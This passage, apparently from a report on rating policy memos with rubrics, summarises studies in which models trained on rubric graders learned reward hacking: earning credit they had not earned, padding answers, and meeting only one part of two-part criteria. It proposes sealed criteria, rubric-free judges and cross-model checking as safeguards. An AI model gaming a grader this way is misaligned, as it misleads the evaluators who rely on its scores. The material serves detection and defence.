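In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. When the grader used in training was weak, the models increasingly received credit they hadn't earned. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger AI judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

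A better grader didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric left things out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a medical model trained on a rubric wrote four times as much as before. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

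The council can look for the same signs.

- The total rises while the score on some criterion falls. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found this pattern in training, and a council that sees only totals would miss it.

- The memos do well on the published rubric and badly on criteria the supplier hasn't seen. The economists can agree on two extra criteria at the start and leave them sealed with the arbiter.

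- Economists who rate the memos without the rubric prefer the older ones.

- An AI grader, if the council uses one, credits criteria that a stronger grader from another company rejects. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this fraction during training, and its remedy is to vary the criteria so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list.

The anchors in the worked case have a weakness that a trained model could exploit. To earn an 8 for contrary evidence, a memo must name the strongest contrary study and explain why the recommendation still holds despite it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the undeserved credits went to answers that met only one part of a requirement like this. The economists should therefore check the two parts separately before choosing a score.

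### What it costs

New Zealand's guide suggests that three to five assessors hold four three-hour meetings to discuss 30 papers, or 24 minutes a paper. They also have to read and score every paper beforehand. The rent memo would take far longer. If the two economists and the arbiter each spend three days on the restatements, the drafting and the practice memos, and then half a day on each memo they rate, rating one memo takes 10.5 days of work in total. Rating 20 with the same rubric takes 39 days, or about two days a memo.

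An AI could do much of the fact-checking. The best system in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents a paper. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a person would still have to look at each error the AI reported. The AI should also be a different model from the one that wrote the memo, because a model checking its own memo might repeat its mistakes.

When the procedure takes too much work, people usually keep doing it badly instead of stopping. The economists cut their reasons to a few words, submit their scores the night before the meeting, and catch fewer of the planted errors because they have stopped opening the sources. A council that can't carry out the full design for every memo would do better to rate fewer memos. For a decision due next week, it could drop the restatements and the negotiated weights and keep the twin memo and one planted error on each side, which would take the economists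 about two days.
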